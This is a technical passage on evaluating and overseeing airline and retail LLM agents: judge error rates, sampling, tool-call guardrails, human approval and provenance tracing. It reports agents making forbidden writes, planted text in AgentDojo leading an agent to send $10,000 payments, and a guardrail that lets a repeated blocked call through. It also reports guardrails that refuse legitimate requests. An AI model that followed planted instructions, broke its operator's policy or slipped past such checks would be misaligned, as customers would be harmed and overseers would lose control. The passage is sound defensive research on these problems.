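Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning, because Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The check is less helpful when two models are almost equally good. In mathematics, Gemma led by only 0.3 points, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated differences of less than one point.

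An airline could have the same problem if its new agent ends more conversations with the kind of confident message that swayed Advani's judges. The new agent could get a higher pass rate without handling more requests correctly, and labels from the old agent would not reveal this. Labelling a random sample from each agent costs more, but the airline then doesn't have to assume that the judge treats both agents alike.

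### Sampling passed episodes and rare failures

If reviewers label only the episodes a judge flags, the judge can appear to catch every failure. In the earlier example of 10,000 episodes, the judge flagged 238, including 40 of the 100 with forbidden writes. Reviewers who read only those 238 would not see the 60 forbidden writes it missed, so they might conclude that its specificity is 100% when it is 40%.

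Suppose annotators also read a random 500 of the 9,762 passed episodes and find three forbidden writes. Each sampled episode represents about 19.5 passed ones, so the estimate is 59 missed forbidden writes, which brings the total to 99. Without this weighting, 43 forbidden writes in 738 labelled episodes would suggest a rate of 5.8%, nearly six times the weighted estimate of 1%.

The estimate is still imprecise because it is based on only three detected forbidden writes. Its 95% interval runs from about 50 to 210 forbidden writes. Tool logs can narrow the interval by identifying the episodes that contain a write, since only those can contain a forbidden one. If only 2,000 of the passed episodes contain a write, a random sample of 500 of those would include about 15 forbidden writes instead of three.

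Correcting the judge's overall failure rate would work badly here. The judge fails 2.38% of episodes, mostly because it wrongly rejects 2% of the correct ones. If the company estimated the false rejection rate from its labels and got 3%, the corrected number of forbidden writes would be negative. Even if annotators read 300 random episodes and found no forbidden writes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

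Other sampling methods concentrate labels on episodes where the judge seems least certain. Merad and colleagues describe a method that gives each episode a known chance of selection based on the judge's uncertainty, then weights each label by the inverse of that chance. Poor uncertainty scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. Every episode must have some chance of selection because judges can be confidently wrong. When Ba and colleagues ranked panel verdicts on Chatbot Arena by risk, almost 20% of the verdicts in the lower-risk half were wrong.

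*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings instead of a success rate. The method draws several random subsets of the data and chooses the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then label only that subset. This took 32.5% fewer labels than random selection, but the researchers did not test the method on success rates.

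### Repeated runs, regular checks and changes

Running one task many times adds less information than running many different tasks. Im's 2,160 episodes came from only 90 tasks, so Im calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks. The judge agreed with gold-state scoring 56.2% of the time, with an interval from 49.6% to 62.7%. That interval is about three times as wide as it would be for 2,160 independent episodes, and about as wide as it would be for 220. A live service has the same problem when one customer makes several requests or a storm causes hundreds of similar cancellations, so a company should resample by customer or event.

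Regular checks also increase the risk of a false alarm. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Merad and colleagues provide a method that keeps the total false-alarm risk below a chosen limit however many times the company checks. Each batch still needs enough human labels for a reliable estimate.

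When a company changes its judge, it can calculate the new judge's sensitivity and specificity using only the episodes already labelled. A new agent needs its own labels, and a policy change may require people to revise the old ones.

The judge's specificity can change with the mix of failures, even if the judge, agent and policy stay the same. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of bookings with a wrong date but only 10% of forbidden cancellations. If three quarters of incorrect episodes are wrong dates and the rest are forbidden cancellations, the judge's specificity is 70%. If a storm reverses those proportions, specificity falls to 30%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a true success rate that stays at 50%, the pass rate rises from 60% to 80%. A company that still corrected the pass rate using the old specificity would report a success rate of 83%. Labelling a fresh random sample would reveal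 the error, and estimating specificity separately for each kind of failure would show where it came from.

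## Guardrails: checks that act while the agent is working

Human reviewers and LLM judges catch a forbidden cancellation only after the reservation is gone. A guardrail can prevent the cancellation by blocking the action, changing it, or referring it to a person before it takes effect.

The same test can serve as a guardrail or an evaluator. A program that compares a proposed cancellation with the booking record is a guardrail if it can stop the cancellation, but an evaluator if it only logs the result, even though it runs before the cancellation.

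A permission setting gives an agent the same tools in every case. Removing an airline agent's cancellation tool would therefore prevent permitted cancellations along with forbidden ones. An instruction in the prompt leaves the decision to the agent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often one agent failed to follow such instructions. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, with the τ²-bench airline policy in its prompt, and 66.3% of its writes broke at least one of the 16 policy rules checked. The figure falls to 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer counts as confirmation of several announced changes, because many violations were second writes without a new confirmation.

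### Where a check can sit

Checks on the incoming message or retrieved text would not have stopped the forbidden cancellation. Filters such as Llama Guard, a model that sorts messages into fixed safety categories, look for harmful content, but the customer's request was ordinary and polite. Checks on retrieved text look for prompt injection, which means instructions that an outsider has planted in a document or record. This cancellation was forbidden because of the booking's date, cabin and insurance, which such checks don't examine.

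Software can save the reservation only before the proposed tool call runs. A check at this point can compare the booking record with the policy. It may also need to read the conversation, since the insurance covers only some reasons for cancelling.

A check on the agent's reply runs too late to stop the cancellation, which has already gone through. It is more useful against an agent that promises a refund and never issues it. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) acknowledges that its check misses such promises because it runs only when the agent proposes a write.

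Human approval can also stop the call, but it depends on who approves. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must ask its user before sending money to anyone outside the family. This protects the user from the agent's mistakes. But a customer who wants a forbidden cancellation would approve it, so the airline needs a staff member who can see the booking record to decide.

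### Turning a policy into rules

The simplest guardrail for tool calls is a rule hand-written by a programmer. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. For the airline, the trigger would be a call to the cancellation tool, the condition would be that none of the grounds for cancelling holds, and the action would be to stop. Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent controlling a robot arm. The rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, but the agent completed 54.26% of safe tasks, down from 58.62% without them. The checks took milliseconds.

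Language models can write the rules, but they make mistakes. One generated AgentSpec rule banned pouring any liquid, which would stop a robot from watering a houseplant. The paper reports 95.56% as both the precision of the generated robot rules and the share of risky cases they stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the 70.96% recall it also reports.

ShieldAgent, another system from 2025, extracts rules from policy documents and combines them in a probabilistic model that checks sequences of actions. According to Kang and colleagues, its tests covered only web tasks without multi-turn user conversations, so they are weak evidence about customer service.

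*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) derives the rules from the user's task. A language model reads the request and lists the tool calls the task requires, with limits on their arguments. The model can revise this list as the agent learns more. A logic solver checks whether each revision would permit anything new, and if so, someone has to approve it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted text meant to redirect an agent, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

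Rules derived from the customer's request would not prevent the forbidden cancellation, because the customer asked to cancel. Progent also accepts fixed rules for all tasks, so the airline could add its conditions there. But Progent's rules examine a tool's name and arguments, and a cancellation call contains a reservation number but not the booking date.

In NOMOS, a language model translates each clause of the company's written policy into candidate rules five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in most runs. Each rule specifies the tools it guards and a condition from a list that people prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy". When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary code tests the condition against tool results and the customer's messages. The code ignores the agent's statements, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

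Structural defects made 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for retail unusable. One retail rule required authentication before any tool call, including the look-ups that authenticate the customer, so no conversation could have got past the first step. NOMOS automatically checks for such defects and repairs or rejects the rules. When Yu and colleagues switched these checks off in a separate test, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules could not work.

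Other rules work as written but don't match the policy. A policy for a telecom company required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Replaying the rule over old episodes exposed the error, because it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

With the finished rules, the share of airline writes that broke a checked clause fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made fewer writes, 116 compared with 353, and the rules blocked 226 attempts. The single-attempt success rate on airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although that difference could be due to chance. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of writes, with no significant change in task success.

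The airline rules also refused some legitimate requests. The policy forbids changing the flights of a basic-economy booking but allows a change of cabin, and one rule blocked both. Yu and colleagues had replayed old episodes to compare their compiled rules with a hand-written set, which agreed with all 228 refusals. The hand-written set contained the same mistake, so the comparison could not reveal it. They found the error when they had a language model review a sample of refusals and checked its objections against the records.

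Rules can reduce success on ordinary tasks much more in other settings. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the NOMOS rules cut successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success rate without an attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules blocked writes to any person, channel or address the user had not named, and many legitimate tasks require the agent to find those by reading. Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks with their own, smaller model. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5% with Progent and to 70.8% with NOMOS. That comparison somewhat favours NOMOS, because its developers had revised their banking policy after seeing how it affected success on ordinary tasks.

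### Using a language model as the check

PolicyGuard uses a language model to review each proposed write. The model receives the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool being called. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the call or blocks it with a message telling the agent what to do next, such as offering travel insurance before booking.

Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, a system that compiles the policy into Python code. The table shows the share of the 50 airline tasks that each agent solved on all four attempts.

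| Agent | No guardrail | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too many legitimate writes. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent's success rate on tasks that require a write fell from 50% to 19%. PolicyGuard did not lower success on those tasks for any agent. With PolicyGuard, all three agents also solved every task that called for a refusal, on all four attempts. Its overall gain is statistically clear when the agents' results are pooled, but less clear for each agent alone. In retail and telecom, it added only about one percentage point.

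The difference probably has more to do with the evidence available to the check than with using a language model. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as depending on the conversation or on an earlier look-up, and they write that ToolGuard's code cannot read the conversation. An agent might make the same booking call whether or not the customer has confirmed it, so a check that receives only the call must give the same answer in both cases and get one of them wrong. When the researchers hid the conversation from a simpler version of their own verifier, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a write. It succeeded in 26% of them when the verifier had the conversation.

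The NOMOS rules track confirmations and look-ups, and in Yu and colleagues' tests they did about as well as a verifier modelled on PolicyGuard. The rules took about three microseconds per decision. The verifier made 347 model calls in 250 episodes and raised their average duration from 21 to 37 seconds. With a smaller model as the verifier, the agent solved 16% of tasks on all five attempts, half as many as with the rules.

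*PolicyGuide* consults a verifier whenever the customer sends a message, so it can direct the agent before the agent proposes a write. In telecom, where the policy prescribes long sequences of steps, this raised the share of tasks completed on all four attempts from 19% to 61%. But tasks took more than five times as long, and the verifier cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task. *PolicyGuide* blocks only the first unauthorised write after each customer message, so the same call will go through if the agent immediately repeats it.

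### Why most blocks can be wrong

If forbidden actions are rare, even an accurate guardrail can block more legitimate actions than forbidden ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are forbidden, and the guardrail catches 90% of those but wrongly stops 5% of the rest. It would block 90 forbidden actions and 495 legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
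| Forbidden | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 blocks, or about 15%, are right. The check itself is good, with a Youden's J of 0.85, higher than that of any evaluator in Im's comparison. To make half of its blocks right while still catching 90 forbidden actions, the company would have to cut wrongful blocks from 5% to about 0.9% of legitimate actions.

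The same check would have much higher precision in many experiments, because their agents break the rules so often. If 10% of actions were forbidden, 67% of its blocks would be correct. Yu and colleagues measured a rate of 66.3% for their unguarded airline agent, and at that rate 97% of the blocks would be correct. A company should therefore estimate how often its own agent proposes forbidden actions before relying on a published precision figure.

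A low share of correct blocks may still be acceptable. The check in the example stops 5.5 legitimate actions for every forbidden one, so it is worthwhile if a forbidden action does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a false block. An improper refund of several hundred dollars probably does if a false block only makes the agent ask one more question. This is less likely if the block ends the conversation and the customer misses a deadline.

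### A controlled test of three gates

Im tested what happens when a model-based verifier can intervene in stages. The experiment used the 2,160 airline and retail episodes described earlier, with 540 in each of four settings:

- **No gate:** every write went through.
- **Verification:** a verifier reviewed each write, but a rejection was only recorded and the write still went through.
- **Correction:** the agent also received the verifier's objection and could redraft up to twice. The last draft then went through, even if the verifier still objected.
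- **Safe termination:** if the last draft failed too, the system blocked the write and ended the episode.

Only the last setting could prevent a write that the agent insisted on. Without gates, agents made a forbidden write in 60 episodes, or 11.1% (19.3% in airline and 0.8% in retail).

Im paired each episode run without gates with an episode of the same task run under all three gates. The table shows how many pairs had different results. A "right decision" means passing the expected-write check.

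| Tasks and agent | Forbidden write only without gates | Forbidden write only with gates | Right decision only without gates | Right decision only with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 9 | 9 | 21 | 14 |
| Airline, GPT-4.1 mini | 11 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 2 | 19 | 10 |

None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The most promising result for the gates was the fall from 11 to 4 in the second row (p = 0.121 before correction). The strongest result was unfavorable to them, in retail with GPT-4.1, where 17 right decisions became wrong and only 4 wrong ones became right (p = 0.030 before correction, 0.240 after).

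Across all the rows, forbidden writes fell from 60 to 54 with the gates, but right decisions also fell, by 30. An episode can fail the expected-write check only through a forbidden write or a missed one, so the agents must have missed 36 more expected writes. These changes may be due to the gates or to chance, but the totals give no reason to think that the gates helped.

Im then traced two retail episodes to find out why the verifier had rejected valid requests. In one, a customer wanted to change a pending order, which the policy allows. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool result, but the verifier received only the first 800 characters of each message. The system blocked the change and ended the episode.

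In the other, a customer asked to cancel some orders and return others. The verifier normally saw the last 20 messages, but if these exceeded 6,000 characters it saw only the last eight. The customer had proved their identity before the messages the verifier saw, so it wrongly reported that nobody had authenticated them. After three rejections the agent gave up. An LLM judge passed both episodes.

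The 800-character limit truncated 59.4% of retail tool results and 27.5% of airline ones, which is consistent with the worse results in retail. However, Im did not measure how many rejections the truncation caused or repeat the experiment with a corrected verifier. The verifier also ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which passed nearly every forbidden write when Im used it as a judge. PolicyGuard's better results with newer models and longer excerpts suggest that the problem was this implementation rather than the idea of checking writes.

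### Does passing every check mean the agent behaved correctly?

Even if a company has turned its policy into guardrails, an agent whose actions all pass them has not necessarily followed the policy. The guardrails may not cover the whole policy, may misjudge an action, or may miss harm that results from several actions combined.

Guardrails usually cover only part of a policy. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve retail sections. Of the 40 retail violations that got past its rules, 21 involved two clauses that no rule covered. An agent that refuses a valid cancellation also passes every check, since it proposes no action to block.

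A check on writes cannot enforce steps that come before the write or involve no write at all. For example, a telecom agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and confirm that the repair worked. *PolicyGuide* reports how often agents solved the problem and followed every applicable step in the right order: 17.5% of 160 runs without a guardrail, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. The paper also proves that even a perfect check on writes guarantees correct procedure only if the first mistake in an episode is always a write.

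A guardrail may also miss violations because it checks the wrong layer of software. *ActPlane* (2026) tested rules for coding agents, which can start programs that then change files on their own. Three guardrails that examined tool calls caught 34 to 40% of violations, while enforcement in the operating system caught 77.2%.

A guardrail that covers an action can still give the wrong result. NOMOS's banking rules required the user to have requested a payment, but they counted any payment to a previous recipient as requested. In one run, the user only asked a question, but planted text led the agent to send four payments of $10,000 to a previous recipient. People may also try to get around a check, so results with honest customers may not hold for everyone.

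Permitted steps can combine into a forbidden result. Suppose an airline agent may read a passenger's passport details and may email customers, but must not email one passenger's details to another. A rule that examines each call separately would allow both steps. *Sapien* (2026) addresses this with policies that describe whole sequences of tool calls. It permits a call only if the sequence so far, including the new call, could still become an allowed one. Its policies can also carry values from one step to the next, so a rule could require the email's recipient to be the passenger whose details the agent just read. Someone still has to anticipate the harmful combination and write a policy for it.

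### Human approval and approval fatigue

People can handle cases that rules describe badly, but when they receive many requests, most of them harmless, they can get used to clicking "approve" without checking properly. This is called approval fatigue. In the base-rate example, a person who approved all 585 blocked actions would be right 85% of the time but would let all 90 forbidden actions through. Checking all 585 properly would take 19.5 hours at two minutes each.

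Asking users for approval less often should help. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, and conclude that the burden on users would be low. That figure measures how often users would be asked, so it is not evidence that they would answer carefully.

In the AgentSpec experiment with coding agents, careful reviewers overruled 17% of the alarms. The rules flagged 333 programs that agents had written in response to risky instructions, and the reviewers allowed 58 that they judged harmless. Ordinary work would probably produce more false alarms, since every instruction in this test was meant to be risky. The reviewers were also researchers examining each case for a paper, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a busy employee would respond late in a shift.

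The 58 allowed programs came from only four of the 25 risk categories, and the inspectors allowed every program the rules flagged in those four. A company that sees this pattern can fix or remove the rule instead of asking people to overrule it each time. To test for fatigue directly, it can mix in simulated requests with known answers and see whether approvers approve more forbidden ones as the day goes on.

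The information approvers receive can also mislead them. In Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment, crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions moved towards them, and an approver who sees "customer eligible, approve cancellation?" may do the same. Showing the booking date, cabin, flight status and insurance beside the relevant policy lets the approver check the agent's conclusion. It also avoids the problem in Im's experiment, where the verifier had to decide without the facts it needed.

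### What guardrail logs can tell an evaluator

A guardrail log records attempts that a check blocked. The final database can't show these attempts, because a blocked cancellation leaves the reservation unchanged, just as a proper refusal would. The log can also show which rules agents break most often. In the NOMOS airline test, missing confirmations caused 61% of the blocks and ineligible cancellations caused 23%.

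The number of blocks is a poor measure of how often an agent misbehaves. In the base-rate example, the check blocks 5.85% of actions. If the agent became twice as likely to propose a forbidden action, the block rate would rise only to 6.7%, because most blocks are false alarms. The correction for judge verdicts works here too, but it requires people to label a random sample of allowed actions as well as blocked ones. Repeated attempts also inflate the count. Im's verifier rejected drafts of the same order change five times, which a simple log would record as five blocks, even though the request was valid.

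Blocked actions are harder to label than completed ones because nobody sees what would have happened next. For this reason, Kang and colleagues do not report PolicyGuard's precision. They do report that it blocked 37 to 58% of proposed writes, depending on the agent, while ToolGuard blocked 71 to 79%. Judging which system's interventions were better also requires the results on completed tasks.

Evaluators also need to know whether an action took effect or was only attempted. PolicyGuard removes a blocked call from the conversation record, so a judge reading that record would not know about the attempt. AgentDojo, by contrast, scores one Slack task by the calls the agent issued, so it counted 11 attacks as successful even though NOMOS had blocked every harmful call in them.

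An "allowed" entry in a guardrail's log does not prove that the action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it. For example, an agent might look up a reservation, see that it does not qualify for cancellation, and cancel it anyway. A guardrail that requires only a look-up would still record the cancellation as allowed.

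A company can learn more about a new guardrail by running it without the power to block, as in Im's verification setting. The actions still take effect, so people can compare what the guardrail would have blocked with what happened. Yu and colleagues similarly replayed their airline rules over 250 old episodes. One rule would have blocked 31 of the 43 flight changes in successful runs, mostly because the agent had made a second change without a new confirmation. The airline would have to settle how it interprets its confirmation rule before turning the guardrail on, because that determines whether those were false blocks.

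## Lineage: tracing an action or a score back to its sources

When an airline finds that its agent has cancelled a reservation against the policy, it still has to find out why. The agent may have used last year's policy, opened the wrong reservation, or had the right facts and ignored them. Each cause needs a different fix, and a guardrail log that lists the cancellation as "allowed" does not show which one occurred.

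Lineage links each action or score to the specific versions of its sources. Logs, traces and version numbers contribute to lineage but don't contain these links. A log lists events chronologically, and a trace groups the events of one episode. If both show that the agent opened a reservation at 14:02 and cancelled it at 14:03, the order alone doesn't show whether the agent used the reservation details when it cancelled. A version number such as "policy 12" identifies a text, but not the episodes in which an agent relied on it.

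With the links in place, a company can trace the cancellation of a reservation back to the policy and facts behind it. If a policy document turns out to contain a mistake, the company can also find every cancellation that relied on it and contact those customers.

### The provenance graph

Lineage is also called provenance, and *PROV-DM*, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a general vocabulary for it. The standard describes how something came about as a graph with three kinds of element. Entities are things, such as documents or database records. Activities, such as tool calls, are events that use or produce entities. Agents are the parties responsible, a broader category than AI agents.

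Suppose a customer cancels a business-class reservation, which the airline's policy always allows. The graph would contain these links, each leading back towards a source:

| Element | Link | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation, now cancelled | produced by | Call to the cancellation tool |
| Call to the cancellation tool | triggered by | Agent's decision to cancel |
| Agent's decision to cancel | used | Policy, version 12 |
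| Agent's decision to cancel | used | Booking record showing business class |
| Booking record, as the agent saw it | produced by | Call to the look-up tool |
| Both tool calls | made by | Agent, version 3.1, on behalf of the airline |

For the forbidden cancellation, the link to the booking record would be missing, or it would lead to a record that shows no grounds for cancelling. If the agent had worked from version 11 of the policy, and that version allowed the cancellation, the airline would need to replace the policy document but wouldn't need to change the agent.

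A link from the decision to the policy shows only that the agent had the policy, not that the policy permitted the action. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues' review of 71 works, defines nine kinds of link for AI agents. None runs directly from an action to the rule that authorised it, though the review mentions such a link as a possible addition. In the meantime, a company can treat each guardrail check as an activity that used a particular policy clause and booking record and produced a verdict.

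### What OpenTelemetry records

Software has to collect these links while the agent is working. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for recording what software does, and its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the facts worth recording. The basic unit is a span, which describes one operation, such as a call to a language model or a tool. An episode's spans form its trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source and settings such as temperature. It also has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered, for example "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". According to Greptime (2026), later versions of the conventions added an event for evaluation results and a span for retrieving documents. The agent's version identifies the policy it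 was using only if the company changes the version number whenever it changes the policy.

The conventions are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) found that everything there still had the status "Development" in December, so field names can change. They have changed before, so a company that searches old traces also needs to know which version its software was following.

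Fields with the same name may still hold different quantities. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's excludes it. Software that copies both counts into the same field makes a heavily cached Anthropic call look almost free.

By default, the spans also omit messages, system instructions and tool-call arguments, the content an investigator would need most. These are optional because they can contain personal data and may be too large for the monitoring system. A default trace of the forbidden cancellation would show a call to the cancellation tool but not the reservation number the agent sent. To reconstruct the episode, the airline has to switch on content capture, or store the content elsewhere and link to it.

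### Influence and support

Even a complete trace doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason for its action, so Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. A document influenced an action if the agent would have behaved differently without it. It supports the action if an outsider who read it and assumed it was true would find the action justified.

For example, an airline agent keeps notes about customers between conversations, and one note wrongly describes a customer as a gold member. The customer asks to cancel an uninsured economy reservation. The agent reads the note and cancels. The note caused the cancellation but would not justify it even if it were true, because membership status does not affect eligibility under the cancellation policy.

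A false note can also count as support, because the survey's definition takes the note's content as given. If the note had listed insurance covering the cancellation, it would have justified the action. When the airline discovers that the customer has no insurance, it can add one link showing that the insurance record contradicts the note and another marking the note as no longer usable. It should keep the note itself, because an investigator needs to see what the agent had read at the time.

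Each kind of link requires a different method to establish it:

| Claim | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent received it | The software passed the booking record to the agent | Automatic logging |
| It influenced the agent | Without the note, the agent would not have cancelled | Rerunning the episode without the note |
| It supports the action | The record shows business class, which the policy accepts | A person or an LLM judge compares the two |
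| The agent cited it | The agent writes that the customer's insurance applies | Reading the agent's own statement |

Wang and colleagues consider the agent's own statements the weakest evidence. They are equally cautious about the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, because that text is also model output. It may cite a note that had no effect or omit the one that changed the decision.

More detailed logs cannot establish whether a source influenced an action or supports it. The survey recommends logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun episodes and on people who judge whether the evidence supports the action. The airline could rerun the gold-member episode 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, using a copy of the database so that no real booking changes. If the agent cancelled in 18 of the runs with the note and 3 of the runs without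 it, the note clearly influenced it. One run of each would be poor evidence because agents behave inconsistently.

Companies have no standard test for how good their lineage is. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence through tool calls and memory to the final action and its repair. Benchmarks for answers based on documents label the evidence but release no tool calls or memory. Security benchmarks include tool calls and attacks but do not label which evidence supports which claim. None of the catalogue's benchmarks measures whether lineage helps a system undo a mistake. None of the systems in the survey's main comparison reports protecting its traces against later changes, which is a problem for any outsider who has to rely on them.

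These findings apply only to the works that Wang and colleagues reviewed, which they found by following citations from 15 starting points. They rated the benchmarks without an independent second rater, and they caution that relevant work they did not find may exist. The gap in tamper protection is the less certain one, because it rests on published descriptions, which may leave out protections that a system has.

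### Finding the step that caused a failure

Lineage should help a company find the step where an episode went wrong, but people often disagree about which step that is, as the annotators of *LongRCA Bench* did. Even careful annotators can disagree. Suppose an agent skips the look-up at step 3, tells the customer at step 5 that the booking qualifies, and cancels it at step 7. The first mistake is at step 3, the first false statement is at step 5, and the damage is at step 7. An annotator could defend any of the three unless the guideline defines what counts as the cause.

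Wang and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators limits the score any system can achieve against their labels. A model that matched one *LongRCA Bench* annotator's choices 40% of the time would be doing about as well as a second annotator, even though 40% looks like a poor result.

Test sets differ in where their labels come from. The survey describes TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark in which people marked the location and type of errors in agents' traces. MAST, also from 2025, classifies failures in multi-agent systems, such as unclear specifications, poor coordination between agents and weak checking of results. Two 2026 projects produce failures deliberately so that the researchers know the cause. AgenTracer inserts faults. It also changes steps and replays the run to see whether the outcome changes. Aegis pairs successful runs with failed ones that contain an inserted error.

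Inserted errors avoid disagreements between annotators, but they may be easier to find than an agent's natural mistakes. An airline could use the same technique on its own agent by taking an episode in which the agent correctly refused to cancel a reservation, changing the booking date in the look-up result so that the reservation appears to qualify, and replaying the episode from there. If the agent now cancels, the airline knows that the altered look-up is the cause and can test whether its diagnostic tool finds it.

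Replay can also test the diagnosis of a real failure. The airline corrects the suspected step and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent refuses the cancellation in most runs, the step mattered. Other steps may have mattered too, because correcting a later one might also have prevented the cancellation.

### The lineage of a score

Evaluation scores also need lineage, because a score can change while the agent stays the same. The pass rate a judge reports depends on the agent, the episodes or test set, the rubric, the judge's model and prompt, and the version of the policy that the judge received. If the company corrects the pass rate for the judge's errors, the corrected rate also depends on the reference labels.

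In an invented case, an airline's judge passes 82% of 1,000 episodes in March and 76% of 1,000 in April. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from 2.4 to 9.6 points. The airline then compares the records behind the two scores:

| Record | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (model, prompt and tools) | Version 3.1 | Version 3.1 |
| Policy | Version 12 | Version 12 |
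| Rubric and judge prompt | Version 5 | Version 5 |
| Reference labels | Set 3 | Set 3 |
| Judge model requested | judge-large | judge-large |
| Judge model that answered | judge-large-0211 | judge-large-0405 |

The airline requested the same judge in both months, but the provider had updated the model without announcing it, so a different model answered in April. Replacing a judge's model can easily change a pass rate by six points, so the update is the likely cause. The records alone do not prove this, since customers might also have made harder requests in April.

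To find out, the airline rescores the March episodes with the updated judge. It can do this only if it kept the full episodes and the exact judge prompt.

| Episodes | Original judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| March | 82% (original score) | 76% (rerun) |
| April | Model no longer available | 76% (original score) |

The drop disappears when the same judge scores both months, so the update explains the drop. If the rerun had given 82%, the airline would have had to look for a change in the agent or in the customers' requests.

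The agent could still have changed a little. With 1,000 episodes a month, the difference between the two 76% scores is uncertain by about 3.7 points either way. If the judge's J is 0.6, the agent's true success rate could have moved by about 6 points either way. To check without a judge, the airline can rerun the agent on the test tasks it attempted in March and compare the results by gold-state scoring. Human labels on a random sample from each month would show whether success on live requests had changed.

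The rerun also gives every March episode two verdicts, which helps the airline decide which judge to use. Suppose the updated judge fails 90 episodes that the original judge passed, and passes 30 that it failed. People label these 120 episodes without seeing either verdict, and their labels match the updated judge on 87 of them. The update has then made the judge more accurate, and the airline can report 76% for both months as a consistent series. Before correcting that figure for the updated judge's errors, the airline has to measure sensitivity and specificity again for that judge.

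A provider might also change a model without changing the name it returns. The records would then look identical, and only regularly testing the judge on the same labelled episodes would reveal the change.

### Gaps in the record

A link may be missing from the graph because the agent skipped a step or because the software failed to record it. If the graph shows no look-up before a cancellation, the airline can check the booking system's own log before concluding that the agent skipped it.

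Some gaps in lineage arise because nobody has connected a piece of software to the tracing system. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that connecting each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

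Sampling creates other gaps. A monitoring system may keep only some traces to limit storage, and Holloran notes that it can choose them using facts available when an operation starts, such as the model's name. At that point nobody knows whether the episode will end in a cancellation. A company that wants lineage for every write therefore has to keep every trace until it knows whether the agent changed any data.

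Agents that remember earlier conversations often store summaries, and a summary can lose the detail that a later action depends on. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that a summary can drop an exact identifier or date and still score well on recall tests. For example, a note that a customer "cancelled a trip last spring because of illness" no longer identifies the reservation. Ding and colleagues want a record of each stored item's source, time and transformations. A link to the original conversation would let an investigator recover the reservation number, if that conversation still exists.

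A company can trace what happens inside an outside service only as far as the provider allows. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export as a public beta in October, which lets customers send traces from Anthropic-hosted agents to their own monitoring tools. An airline may still be unable to see inside a payment company's systems, in which case its graph would end at the request it sent and the reply it received.

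Keeping everything takes a lot of storage, partly because an agent resends the conversation with each call to the model. If an episode contains 20,000 tokens, or roughly 80 kilobytes of text, and the agent makes 15 calls, storing every call in full could take up to 1.2 megabytes, or about 12 gigabytes for 10,000 episodes. Storing each message once and linking to it would reduce this to less than one gigabyte.

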